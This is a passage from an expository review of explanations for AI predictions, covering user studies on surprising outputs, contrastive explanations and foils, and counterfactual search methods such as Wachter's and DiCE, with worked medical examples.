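| Nursery | Yes | 74 | 35 | 68% |
| Nursery | No | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| Telephone | Yes | 78 | 72 | 52% |
| Telephone | No | 39 | 6 | 87% |

The shares exclude answers of "both" and "neither". With the telephone tree, people had almost no preference when they expected the prediction and a very strong one when they didn't. Maruf and colleagues conclude that the conflict texts are especially valuable when expectation and prediction disagree, but they tested each row separately, not the difference between rows. For the nursery, the gap between 68% and 79% could be due to chance, since a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.15, even before accounting for each person having judged several cases.

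The ratings suggest a slightly different explanation: surprise made a bare list of reasons seem worse, rather than making the conflict text seem better. For the nursery tree, participants rated how well each text helped them understand the system's reasoning. The conflict text averaged 3.61 whether or not the prediction was expected, while the plain path averaged 3.20 for expected predictions and 2.66 for unexpected ones.

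The conflict texts averaged 60 words and the plain ones 29, and people often like longer explanations. Length can't fully explain the result, because the texts for the fourth conflict, in which the outcome was expected all along, did no better than the plain path. The study also counted a guess of "can't decide" as a disagreement, so its disagreements include people who had no firm expectation as well as people whose guess differed from the tree's prediction.

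*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier data and a further experiment that tested more directly whether people want to know what would change a prediction. The researchers asked 89 people to imagine being a patient whose risk of heart disease had been predicted by a decision tree, gave them a goal, and let them choose follow-up questions. "Which factor changes will result in a specific different prediction for me?" ranked first when the goal was to understand the system or to change the prediction, and second when it was to keep the prediction.

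Those choices suggest strong demand for counterfactuals, but people can choose a question without benefiting from the answer. When the goal was to change the prediction, people rated the counterfactual answer 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, against 5.12 for the plain explanation. When the goal was to understand the system, the scores were 6.05 and 5.90, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show what surprised people want, because the prediction differed from the participant's guess in only 13% of cases and Maruf and colleagues left disagreement out of the analysis.

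### What surprised people ask for

When people ask why something happened, they often have in mind something else they expected to happen, called the foil. Research on how people explain things to one another therefore suggests that a system should give an ordinary explanation when its output is expected, but when the output is unexpected, it should explain why it produced that output instead of the expected one.

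Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested this rule in *That's (not) the output I expected!* They showed 181 people a text classifier's outputs, each with an explanation. Factual explanations gave the reason the classifier chose a class, while what they called counterfactual explanations gave the reason it chose that class rather than another.

The results supported half of the rule, that factual explanations suit outputs people expect. When the output was unexpected, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although Riveiro and Thill saw signs that the counterfactual ones contained some of what people needed. They call the result somewhat surprising, given the research on human explanation.

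Picking the wrong alternative doesn't seem to be the reason. The hypothesis in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) concerned counterfactual explanations that contained the foil the person expected. How a system could identify that foil is a separate problem. The slides also state the hypothesis in terms of correct and incorrect predictions, which treats unexpected outputs as wrong. That is reasonable when anyone can tell a text's class by reading it, but not for the pneumonia patient, where the doctor's forecast may be the wrong one.

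This may also explain the disappointing result. Someone who can see that a program has misclassified a text probably wants to know what went wrong inside the program. They don't need to be told what separates the two classes, and an explanation that justifies the wrong answer, even by contrast with the right one, doesn't show what went wrong.

Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, then asked people what explanations they wanted, again using scenarios with a text classifier. One group picked a type of explanation from a list, and another (55 people, according to Riveiro's slides) answered in their own words. For expected outputs, the answers were fairly clear. Most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. For unexpected outputs, the people choosing from a list agreed much less. Those answering in their own words leaned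 slightly towards what Riveiro and Thill call a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the system's internal workings led to the output.

Riveiro and Thill think the difference shows that such results depend on how an experiment is set up, and that this may explain some of the variation in the literature. The list of options may have contributed to the difference. The slides show five types, apparently the options participants could choose from: factual, counterfactual, a hybrid of the two, other information, and no explanation. If so, a person who wanted to know how the program worked could only have ticked "other information". Free-text answers may be biased in the opposite direction, since "how does it work?" is easy to write for someone who has never seen a counterfactual explanation and wouldn't think to request one. Different people also answered in the two formats, so some of the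 difference may just be between the groups.

The two research groups' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether contrast helps a surprised person. Maruf and colleagues asked which of two texts was better, while Riveiro and Thill asked whether an explanation was appropriate. A text can be clearly better than another and still not be good enough, and a score of 3.61 out of 5 for understanding is only moderate. Neither study showed surprised people a changed case. The conflict texts described what the tree had learned, and the 2021 study defined its counterfactuals by the contrast between two outputs, not by a change to the input.

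The model's prediction for a changed case can also be surprising. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 users of an online drawing game in which a program guesses what they drew. Examples similar to the user's drawing made people feel they understood the program better. Counterfactual examples didn't always improve their view of it, because they exposed the program's limitations and could be confusing. The pneumonia doctor faces a similar problem after learning that the patient would have been given a bed if they didn't have asthma.

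The assumption that a surprised user wants a counterfactual has rather weak support. Surprised people are less satisfied with a bare list of reasons, but they don't agree on what else they want. Riveiro suggests, only as brainstorming, that people may first need to learn how a system works, and that counterfactuals could be useful once they know the basics.

The two needs overlap more than the experiments' categories imply. For example, a doctor who deleted asthma from twenty patients' records and saw the estimated risk rise every time would have learned something about how the model works.

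## Why this rather than that: choosing the outcome to compare with

The pneumonia model can only recommend admitting the patient or not admitting them, so a doctor who asks "why this advice?" must be asking why it wasn't the other. If a model recommends one of three drugs, the same question is ambiguous. The doctor may have expected either of the other two, and a good answer about one can be useless to a doctor who expected the other.

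### "Why P rather than Q?"

The philosopher Peter Lipton worked out much of the theory behind such questions. *Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) starts from the view that people explain an event by giving its causes. On this view, a cause can explain an event even if the cause is itself unexplained. A doctor can understand that asthma kept a patient's predicted risk low without knowing why the model treats asthma that way.

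Most of an event's causes don't help the person asking why it happened. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that people often want to know why P happened rather than Q, where P is the actual event and Q is the foil. In one of his examples, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought didn't, but the government's failure to store enough food might. The famine has the same causes in both cases, but which cause explains it depends on the foil.

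Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lipton's rule for a good answer, the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones doesn't. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain the difference between them.

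David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton tests this rule on Lewis's visit to Monash University in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if Oxford didn't invite him too. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation still satisfies Lewis's rule, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash.

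Lipton admits that his rule has gaps. It works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. A model's prediction usually involves one case that could have turned out in several ways, so it is less clear what would count as a "counterpart". There may also be several differences between P and Q, some of which favour Q.

For such cases he thinks it may help to ask what would have been different beforehand if P had not happened. That question is vague, because a runner who won a race could have lost it in many ways. It is easier to say what would have been different if the runner had lost to a particular rival. Looking for a changed case raises the same kind of backward question, and naming the foil makes it more definite too.

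The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work to AI researchers' attention in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of what philosophers, psychologists and social scientists have learned about explanation. In a 2018 paper, Miller gives two reasons to take contrastive questions seriously. The first is that the foil is a clue to what the questioner doesn't know. The second is that a contrastive question is easier to answer than a plain "why?", because the answer only has to explain the difference between the two outcomes.

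That doesn't guarantee people will prefer contrastive answers. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to judge six kinds of explanation in written scenarios, one of them about a retired woman whose bank refuses her a loan. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and people's judgements depended on the situation and on their own traits. But these explanations compared two cases, like Smith and Jones, by setting the applicant beside other people or her own past. The finding is therefore only loosely relevant to explanations that compare two possible outputs for one case.

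### Comparing outcomes versus changing the case

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same case, while a counterfactual explanation changes the case until the other outcome appears. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) write that a contrastive explanation usually states that the decision was X rather than Y because certain features are present and others absent. They note that people often confuse the two kinds of explanation. Some researchers add to the confusion by calling Y, the foil, a "counterfactual".

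The confusion does little harm when there are only two possible outputs, because any change that moves the model off one must move it to the other. A doctor learns nearly the same thing from "the advice was not to admit, rather than to admit, because the patient has asthma" and "without asthma, the advice would have been to admit."

Even the pneumonia model has more than one foil if the doctor is thinking about the risk figure instead of the advice. If the doctor expected "admit", the same patient would have had to be 83 for the model to give that advice. If the doctor expected a risk of about 30%, the patient would have had to be 93.

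The difference between contrastive and counterfactual explanations is easier to see when a model has three possible outputs. Suppose the hospital has another model, which scores three drugs for a patient with an infection and recommends the one with the highest total. Each drug gains points for how well it treats the infection and loses points for two facts about this patient, who takes a blood thinner and often fails to finish long courses of tablets.

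| Drug | Effect on the infection | Patient takes a blood thinner | Patient often fails to finish long courses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| C | 8 | −5 | 0 | 3 |

The model recommends drug A, but the doctor expected drug C, which is the strongest and has the shortest course. Subtracting C's row from A's gives −2 for the effect on the infection, +5 for the blood thinner and −1 for the length of the course. So the doctor was right about C's advantages but had overlooked the blood thinner.

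If the software compares A with B instead, the differences are −1, 0 and +2. The doctor reads that the model ranked A above B because the patient might not finish the longer course. This explanation is true, but the doctor didn't ask about B. It may even mislead, because the risk of not finishing a long course sounds like a reason to choose C, so the doctor could easily conclude that the model had made a mistake.

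A list of everything in A's favour wouldn't help much either. It would include A's effect on the infection. That effect is a cause of the recommendation, but it can't explain why the model chose A rather than C, because C treats the infection better.

The same problem affects changed cases. Without the blood thinner, C would score 8 and the model would recommend it. If the patient reliably finished long courses, A would score 6, B 7 and C 3, and the model would recommend B. Each change alters only one feature, so a program that searched for any different output could return either one, but the change that leads to B doesn't answer the doctor's question. If A and C were the only drugs, the program couldn't make this mistake, because A would still score higher than C if the patient were more reliable.

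### Finding out what the person expected

The simplest way for software to get a foil is to take the model's second choice. This needs no information about the user, but in the drug example it gives B, the wrong foil for this doctor. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object that such a foil comes from the model's reasoning and needn't match a person's. They trained a separate model to predict what people would choose in a task about recommending exercise. Its foil differed from the task model's second choice between 35% and 40% of the time. That result doesn't show which foil was closer to what a given person was thinking.

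The software could also ask doctors to enter their own choice before they see its recommendation, and that choice is the right foil. But this adds a step, and Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to dislike getting advice from an AI after they had already decided.

The remaining option is to predict what the person would have said. In medicine, the foil could be whatever the official guidelines recommend. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which clinicians wanted explanations that compared an AI's suggestion with the existing standard of care. A developer could also train a model on people's past decisions, or on those of one particular doctor. Predicting the person's answer saves them a step, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong, especially if people disagree a lot.

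*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to explain a decision without a foil. In its example, a household robot has put a birthday cake on the patio. The cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the evening is cold. When the owner asks why the cake is outside, the useful answer depends on what the owner doesn't know. One owner may not have realised that the cake won't fit in the fridge, and another may think that the patio is still warm.

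Their robot would keep a record of its dealings with the owner. Each fact or rule behind its actions would gain support if the owner had mentioned it, seen it, or gone along with it before. When asked for an explanation, the robot would give the piece of its reasoning with the least support, since that is most likely to surprise the owner. A drug-recommending program built this way might have recorded that the doctor had discussed the patient's unfinished courses but had never opened the list of current medicines. It would then mention the blood thinner, which is the right answer, without working out that the doctor expected C.

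Spillner and colleagues argue that if a person and a system reach different conclusions, the cause must be something they don't share. That seems right for the systems they have in mind, which reason from explicit facts and rules, but the robot may still be unable to find the cause. Spillner and colleagues accept that several facts may lack support at the same time. The owner may also know something that isn't among the robot's facts, such as that the neighbour's dog gets onto the patio, and then nothing in the robot's reasoning will reveal the disagreement.

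They present this as a proposal and haven't tried it on users. They also recognise that it suits home use better than medicine or law, where it may be more important that everyone gets the same explanation or a complete one.

### An experiment with predicted foils

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a predicted foil helps. Their participants recommended exercise for fictional people, choosing from seven options such as swimming, boxing and pilates. One of these people, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who is not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The correct answer was the one that best matched the judgement of an expert in human movement. Participants without help got about 30% right.

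The system that produced the explanations had four parts:

- A task model recommends an exercise, which for Natalie is pilates.
- A human model predicts the likeliest choice of an ordinary person, leaving out the exercise that the task model has recommended. For Natalie this is resistance training.
- A contrast module scores both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and keeps the dimensions on which they differ.
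- A language model, GPT-4, turns those differences into a short text.

The text for Natalie says that although resistance training may be better for building muscle, pilates does more for her flexibility. It leaves out group and indoor activity, using the same subtraction as the drug example.

The researchers built the human model from 100 choices by 20 people. It correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would rank higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was a rather rough guide to any individual.

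Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed results from 628 of them. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The task model was simulated so that the researchers could control its mistakes, and it was right on 10 of the 14 assisted questions, or 71.4%. One group had no AI. Another saw a recommendation with a one-sided explanation, which listed the points in favour of the recommendation without comparing it to anything.

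The other three groups got contrastive explanations. In the predicted-foil group, the screen showed the human model's prediction as the choice that "many people" would make. The random-foil group saw the same layout, but the software picked the foil at random from the other six exercises. People in the last group chose an exercise first, and then the software compared its recommendation with their choice. Those whose choice matched the recommendation got a one-sided explanation.

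The table gives the share of correct answers on the final five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference from the no-AI group in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Group | Final test score | Effect size against no AI | Overreliance |
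|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) | 0.58 |
| Own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) | 0.59 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | | |

After correction for multiple comparisons, all three contrastive groups did significantly better than the no-AI group on the final test, but the one-sided group didn't. People who had seen predicted foils also did significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations (d = 0.35, p = 0.02). The gap between 0.47 and 0.39 is modest, less than half a question on a five-question test.

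The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by d = 0.26, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random foil did fairly well because almost any exercise on the list suits a person in some respect. A randomly chosen drug would usually be a much worse comparison.

The theory calls for using people's own answers as foils, so it is a little awkward that those foils didn't produce the best scores. The own-answer group did not differ significantly from the predicted-foil group (d = 0.18) or the one-sided group (d = 0.16), so the order of the three may be due to chance. If the predicted foil really is better, there are two plausible reasons. People in the own-answer group saw no comparison on questions where their answer matched the recommendation. The predicted foil was also always a wrong answer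 that many people would find tempting, so seeing it could have helped participants avoid mistakes they hadn't made yet.

People in the own-answer group felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the task. Feeling competent didn't correlate with how much people learned, so these ratings are a poor guide to which explanation teaches more. The benefits also varied within the predicted-foil group, where people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 0.52 on the final test and the others got 0.42.

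While they had the AI's help, people scored 0.56 with a predicted foil, 0.57 with their own answer as the foil and 0.58 with one-sided explanations. These differences were not significant. All three scores were far above the 0.31 that people scored without AI, but a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.71. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

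No type of explanation made people significantly less likely to follow wrong recommendations. The experiment was a hard test for the predicted foil, though. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest, and the foil was the answer ranked next, which was also wrong. Participants had to reject both exercises on the screen to get the question right. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect a predicted foil would have when the person's expectation is right and the model is wrong, which is the case a doctor facing an unexpected recommendation has most reason to worry about.

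People who gave their own answers could choose the right exercise and then read an argument for a wrong one. In earlier research, people who had already decided were less likely to follow bad advice that came with a one-sided explanation. Buçinca and colleagues did not find that effect here, and suspect that an argument aimed directly at someone's own choice is more persuasive.

Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable than those among the groups that had AI help. The researchers recruited 800 people and removed some for answering too fast or too slowly. They also removed people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help, which may have raised those groups' averages.

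The participants were crowdworkers doing one task, and they took the final test right after the assisted questions, so we don't know how long the learning would have lasted. The test measured how well they could choose exercises, not how well they understood the model or could predict its output. The explanation compared two exercises for Natalie without changing any of her details, so we also don't know whether people would have learned more or less from seeing which exercise the AI would have recommended if she had not cared about flexibility.

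## How the changed case is found

The doctor with the pneumonia patient found two revealing changed cases by trying a few, which is practical when a model has three features. With thirty features, a program has to search for them. Many changed cases will reverse the advice, so the program also needs a rule for which one to return. The usual rule is to return the case nearest the original, and much of the difficulty is in defining "nearest".

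### The search

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match past records. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the model gives a chosen output. Their program looks for the changed case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case, and y′ is the target output. The first term is the squared difference between the output and the target, and the second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two cases. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance. The program starts with a low λ, finds the x′ with the lowest total, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

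To find the lowest total, the program works out how a small change to each feature would affect it, adjusts the features slightly to lower it, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues use ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. The search can get stuck at a case that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

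Suppose the target risk for the pneumonia patient is 20%, and that changing the age by ten years or removing the asthma each adds 1 to the total. At λ = 100, the lowest total comes from leaving the patient unchanged, because missing the target by 8.1 percentage points adds only 0.65. At λ = 1,000 the best changed case is the patient aged 81, and at λ = 10,000 it is the patient aged 82. If ages are whole years, raising λ further doesn't change the result, because the 19.8% risk at 82 is closer to 20% than the 20.6% at 83. But at 82 the advice is still not to admit, so the developer has to set the target slightly above the threshold.

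The case without asthma scores even worse. Removing the asthma gives a risk of 37.8%, and the formula counts 17.8 points above the target as a bigger miss than 8.1 points below it. The program would never return this case, even with no penalty for removing the asthma. That makes no sense for a doctor who wants to know what would reverse the advice, since a change that overshoots the target still reverses it.

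*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) avoids this problem with a different penalty. Its method, DiCE, is for models with two possible outputs and typically a threshold of 50%. If the target is "yes", the penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability (the z of the pneumonia model). The penalty falls to zero when s reaches 1, a probability of about 73%, and stays there for higher scores.

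### What counts as near

If any predicted risk of at least 20% counts as a success, successful cases are compared only by their distance from the original. The patient's predicted risk would reach that threshold if the patient were 13 years older or did not have asthma.

| Scale | Cost of removing asthma | Cost of 13 more years | Nearest changed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years cost 1 | 1 | 1.3 | No asthma |
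| Fifteen years cost 1 | 1 | 0.87 | Aged 83 |

Both rows use the same model and patient. The analyst's choice of scale determines whether the doctor learns about the asthma term or is told that the patient is not quite old enough.

Wachter and colleagues suggest taking the scale from the data. They divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which for age is the median of how far patients' ages lie from the median age. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot among patients. If half the patients in a hospital's records are within ten years of the median age, the MAD is ten years. A second hospital that treats a wider range of ages might have a MAD of fifteen years, and could get the other explanation from the same model for the same patient. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders whose data differ in a similar way, so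 that a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for the other.

The MAD doesn't work for a feature like asthma. If fewer than half of the patients have it, the median is "no" and most patients don't differ from the median, so the MAD is zero and the distance can't be divided by it. DiCE instead counts any change of category as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered using how common each category is, but that may not reflect how hard a change is to make. Getting a new degree, for example, is difficult however many people have one. They let users set their own weights, which at least makes the choice visible.

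The shape of the distance matters too. In the law school example of Wachter and colleagues, one white student with an above-average prediction got three quite different answers about what would make it average:

| Distance used | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (as recorded) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
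| Absolute differences, scaled by the MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The impossible grade average of −1.6 comes up because, without scaling, a drop of five grade points counts no more than a drop of five exam points, even though grade averages vary over a much smaller range. Scaling fixes that, but minimizing squared differences still changes both features. With squares, two half-size changes add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while one full-size change counts as 1, so spreading the change across features gives a smaller total. With absolute differences, both options total 1, which is why absolute differences tend to produce changed cases that alter only a few features.

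### Requirements beyond nearness

Researchers want more from a changed case than closeness to the original. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives a typical list of requirements, and DiCE adds diversity. A changed version of the pneumonia patient's case could easily violate any of them.

| Requirement | Usual name | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The output really changes | Validity | Aged 82 |
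| The change is small | Proximity | Aged 95 |
| Few features change | Sparsity | No asthma and aged 71 |
| The case is realistic | Plausibility | Aged 125 |
| Several answers differ from one another | Diversity | Aged 83, and aged 84 |

DiCE searches for a whole set of changed cases at once, by minimising

average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

To measure diversity, the method computes a similarity of 1/(1 + distance) for every pair of changed cases and takes the determinant of the resulting matrix. For two cases with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If ten years count as a distance of 1, "aged 83" and "aged 84" are 0.1 apart, so their similarity is 0.91 and their diversity is 0.17. "Aged 83" and "no asthma" are 2.3 apart, so their similarity is 0.30 and their diversity is 0.91. Unless the developer gives diversity very little weight, the doctor will therefore see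 the asthma case along with the age case, even on the scale where the age case is nearer.

According to Ferrario and Loi, DiCE handles sparsity after the search by restoring altered numerical features to their original values as long as this does not change the output. Users can rule out unrealistic cases by setting a permitted range for a feature. The search stops after at most 5,000 steps, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that some of its cases may not reach the target output.

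In practice, validity seems to be less of a problem than plausibility. In the experiments from *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), DiCE almost always changed the output, but some of its changed cases lay away from the real data. On one set of credit card records, the average path from the original to DiCE's changed case was 35.3 units long, compared with 7.2 for the paper's own method. This comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and DiCE did less badly on some other datasets.

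*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes another program, CFNOW, which first finds any case that changes the output, however far it is from the original, and then improves it. DiCE now offers three more searches, according to *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022). One looks for changed cases among the training records, so it could show the pneumonia doctor a real earlier patient whom the model would have admitted. Such a patient is certainly plausible, but may differ from the current one in several ways, which makes it harder to tell which differences changed the prediction.

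### Explanation is not recourse

For recourse, the change must also be actionable, meaning that the person can make it. Developers therefore often freeze features such as age and race before the search begins.

Freezing features can hide the one that explains a surprising prediction. Here that feature is asthma, which a developer who wanted only actionable changes would freeze because a patient can't stop having it. If age could still rise, the program would return the same patient at age 83, a change that would require waiting 13 years. If the developer also froze age, only blood pressure could change, and neither of its values reverses the advice, so the program would find nothing.

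Barocas and colleagues see the same danger in credit decisions. An explanation that favours whatever is easiest to change may hide the fact that the decision depended largely on race, and leave the applicant believing that the outcome was under their control. When Mothilal and colleagues allowed DiCE to change such features, some of the cases it produced differed from the original in race or gender. They regard this as a way to find bias in a model.

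The two purposes also require different measures of distance. Barocas and colleagues argue that distance in recourse should reflect how much money, effort or time a change would take for the person concerned. A doctor investigating a surprising prediction has no use for that information. The doctor needs to know about the patient's asthma, even though it would be easier to bring their blood pressure back to normal than to remove the asthma.

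*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compares counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the features that mattered most, in order. Credit scoring already uses similar lists. Participants played career counsellors helping students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. They had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent.

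The employer's feedback was either a counterfactual, which showed star ratings that would have been enough, or reason codes naming the three most important skills. The formula behind the decisions was the same type as the pneumonia model's and did not account for the timetable. On some timetables, students needed two semesters to finish the courses the feedback pointed to, but on others they needed three, although a different selection would have worked in two. The first follow-up experiment replaced the single counterfactual with a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and the second replaced it with a pair of counterfactuals.

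| Experiment | Feedback | Accepted | Semesters, if the feedback suited the timetable | Semesters, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 (100 people) | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

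The semester figures are averages over accepted applications, each of which took two or three semesters. So when the feedback didn't suit the timetable, about nine in ten successful plans based on a single counterfactual needed the third semester, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. The single counterfactual didn't get significantly more students accepted either. A pair of counterfactuals did, but if neither suited the timetable, most people still took three semesters. Even so, about three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals to the reason codes.

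Upadhyay and colleagues designed the unsuitable timetables to make the counterfactual slow, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. They argue that it is probably common, because no algorithm has information about everything that matters in a person's life. But the task also suited reason codes unusually well, because its scoring formula always added the same amount for an extra star in a given skill. If the value of one skill had depended on another, a single ranking would have been a worse guide.

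Participants' comments suggest why the counterfactual was slow to use. Most people who were shown it took the changed case as an instruction and copied the courses it implied, even though this was only one of seven combinations that would have worked. Those with reason codes more often weighed the timetable against the list.

### Many true answers

If seven combinations would have worked, a sceptic could fairly say that showing one of them tells us more about the program that picked it than about the model. Two runs on the same patient may not even return the same case, because the search starts from random points. Theory doesn't settle which case to show either. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out properties that a method might have, such as always returning an explanation, or giving the same explanations to all cases with the same decision. It finds no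 single definition of a counterfactual, because each compatible set of properties produces a different kind.

Wachter and colleagues largely accept the point. They think several different changed cases will often be more informative than one ideal nearest case. This works well for the pneumonia doctor, who doesn't have to choose between "without asthma" and "at 83" because both are true. Giving several cases is less attractive to a lender because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, enough of them will reveal the model.

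Their paper's title refers to hidden assumptions, which raise further objections. One is that a change to a feature corresponds to something a person can do. A borrower told to raise her income might change jobs, which would shorten her time with her current employer and could get her refused again. Another is that following the advice affects nothing else in her life, but staying in a job to get a loan might mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere. Both assumptions are serious problems for recourse, but the pneumonia doctor removes the asthma from the record only to test the model and isn't going to carry out the change in real life.

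The assumption that training data can put different features on a common scale affects explanations, as the pneumonia example showed. So do the assumptions that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and always responds to a feature in the same direction. For example, a lender's model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Loans also vary in interest rate, so there are more than two outcomes, and an applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheap one. Defining the foil precisely, for example as a loan below a given rate, solves this last problem but not the others.

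This freedom leaves room for manipulation. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose to explain how to get the interest rate that earns the lender the most. Someone selling the pneumonia model who wanted to hide the asthma term would only have to choose a scale on which a difference of more than 13 years counts as a distance of 1, or hold asthma fixed on the grounds that patients can't change it. Every explanation would still be true, and both choices would look like normal practice.

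One remedy is to make the developer fix and publish the scale and the frozen features before anyone asks for an explanation. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed would be a good place to publish them. But a published scale can still be a bad one, so it is better to let the doctor run the model on changed cases they choose. They can then delete the asthma whatever scale the developer chose.

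### Changed cases that look like nothing real

Computer scientists already knew how to find the smallest change that makes an image classifier give a different answer. They call the result an adversarial example, and the change is often too slight for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues call what one of these methods finds "a counterfactual by a different name". *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work showing that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent under certain conditions. But people learn little about a classifier's answer from a second picture that looks identical to the first.

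Invisible changes are much less of a problem in a short table of readable features, where a missing diagnosis of asthma is easy to notice. Wachter and colleagues also note that the usual adversarial methods make tiny changes to many inputs, whereas a distance based on absolute differences tends to produce larger changes to a few. They concede that images need more research. An invisible change still shows a developer that the model is fragile, but it doesn't explain to a user why the model gave its original answer.

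*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* shows how much valid counterfactuals for the same image can differ. The researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to change a correctly read 9 into an image the network would read as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for images the network is confident about produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third method, REVISE, uses a separate model that has learned what real digits look like, and it produced a much more plausible image. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

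Some of the third image's plausibility comes from the separate model, so the image could make it seem that the network has learned what a 7 looks like when it hasn't. The paper therefore distinguishes two properties. A changed case is plausible if it resembles real examples of the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the network itself has learned to associate with that class. This is narrower than the everyday idea of faithfulness, which all three images would meet because the network does give the stated output for each.

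The paper's own method, ECCCo, puts faithfulness first by adding two terms to the usual search. One is an "energy" computed from the network, which is low for inputs that the network strongly associates with the target class. The other penalizes inputs that leave the network uncertain between several classes. The changed image should look like a 7 if the network has learned a sensible idea of a 7, and should look wrong otherwise, so the user can see that there is a problem.

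That seems the right priority for someone investigating an unexpected prediction, because a program that returns only realistic cases may miss the strange ones where the model's faults are easiest to see. For recourse, the priority should probably be reversed, since a borrower needs a goal that real borrowers have reached. However, ECCCo requires access to the network's gradients, which a doctor using a vendor's software is unlikely to have.

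*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a point of comparison, but notes that DiCE and similar methods were designed for fixed, trained models. With in-context learning, a model makes its prediction from examples supplied along with the case. A changed case that gets a different prediction with one set of examples may not get it with another, even if nobody has retrained the model.

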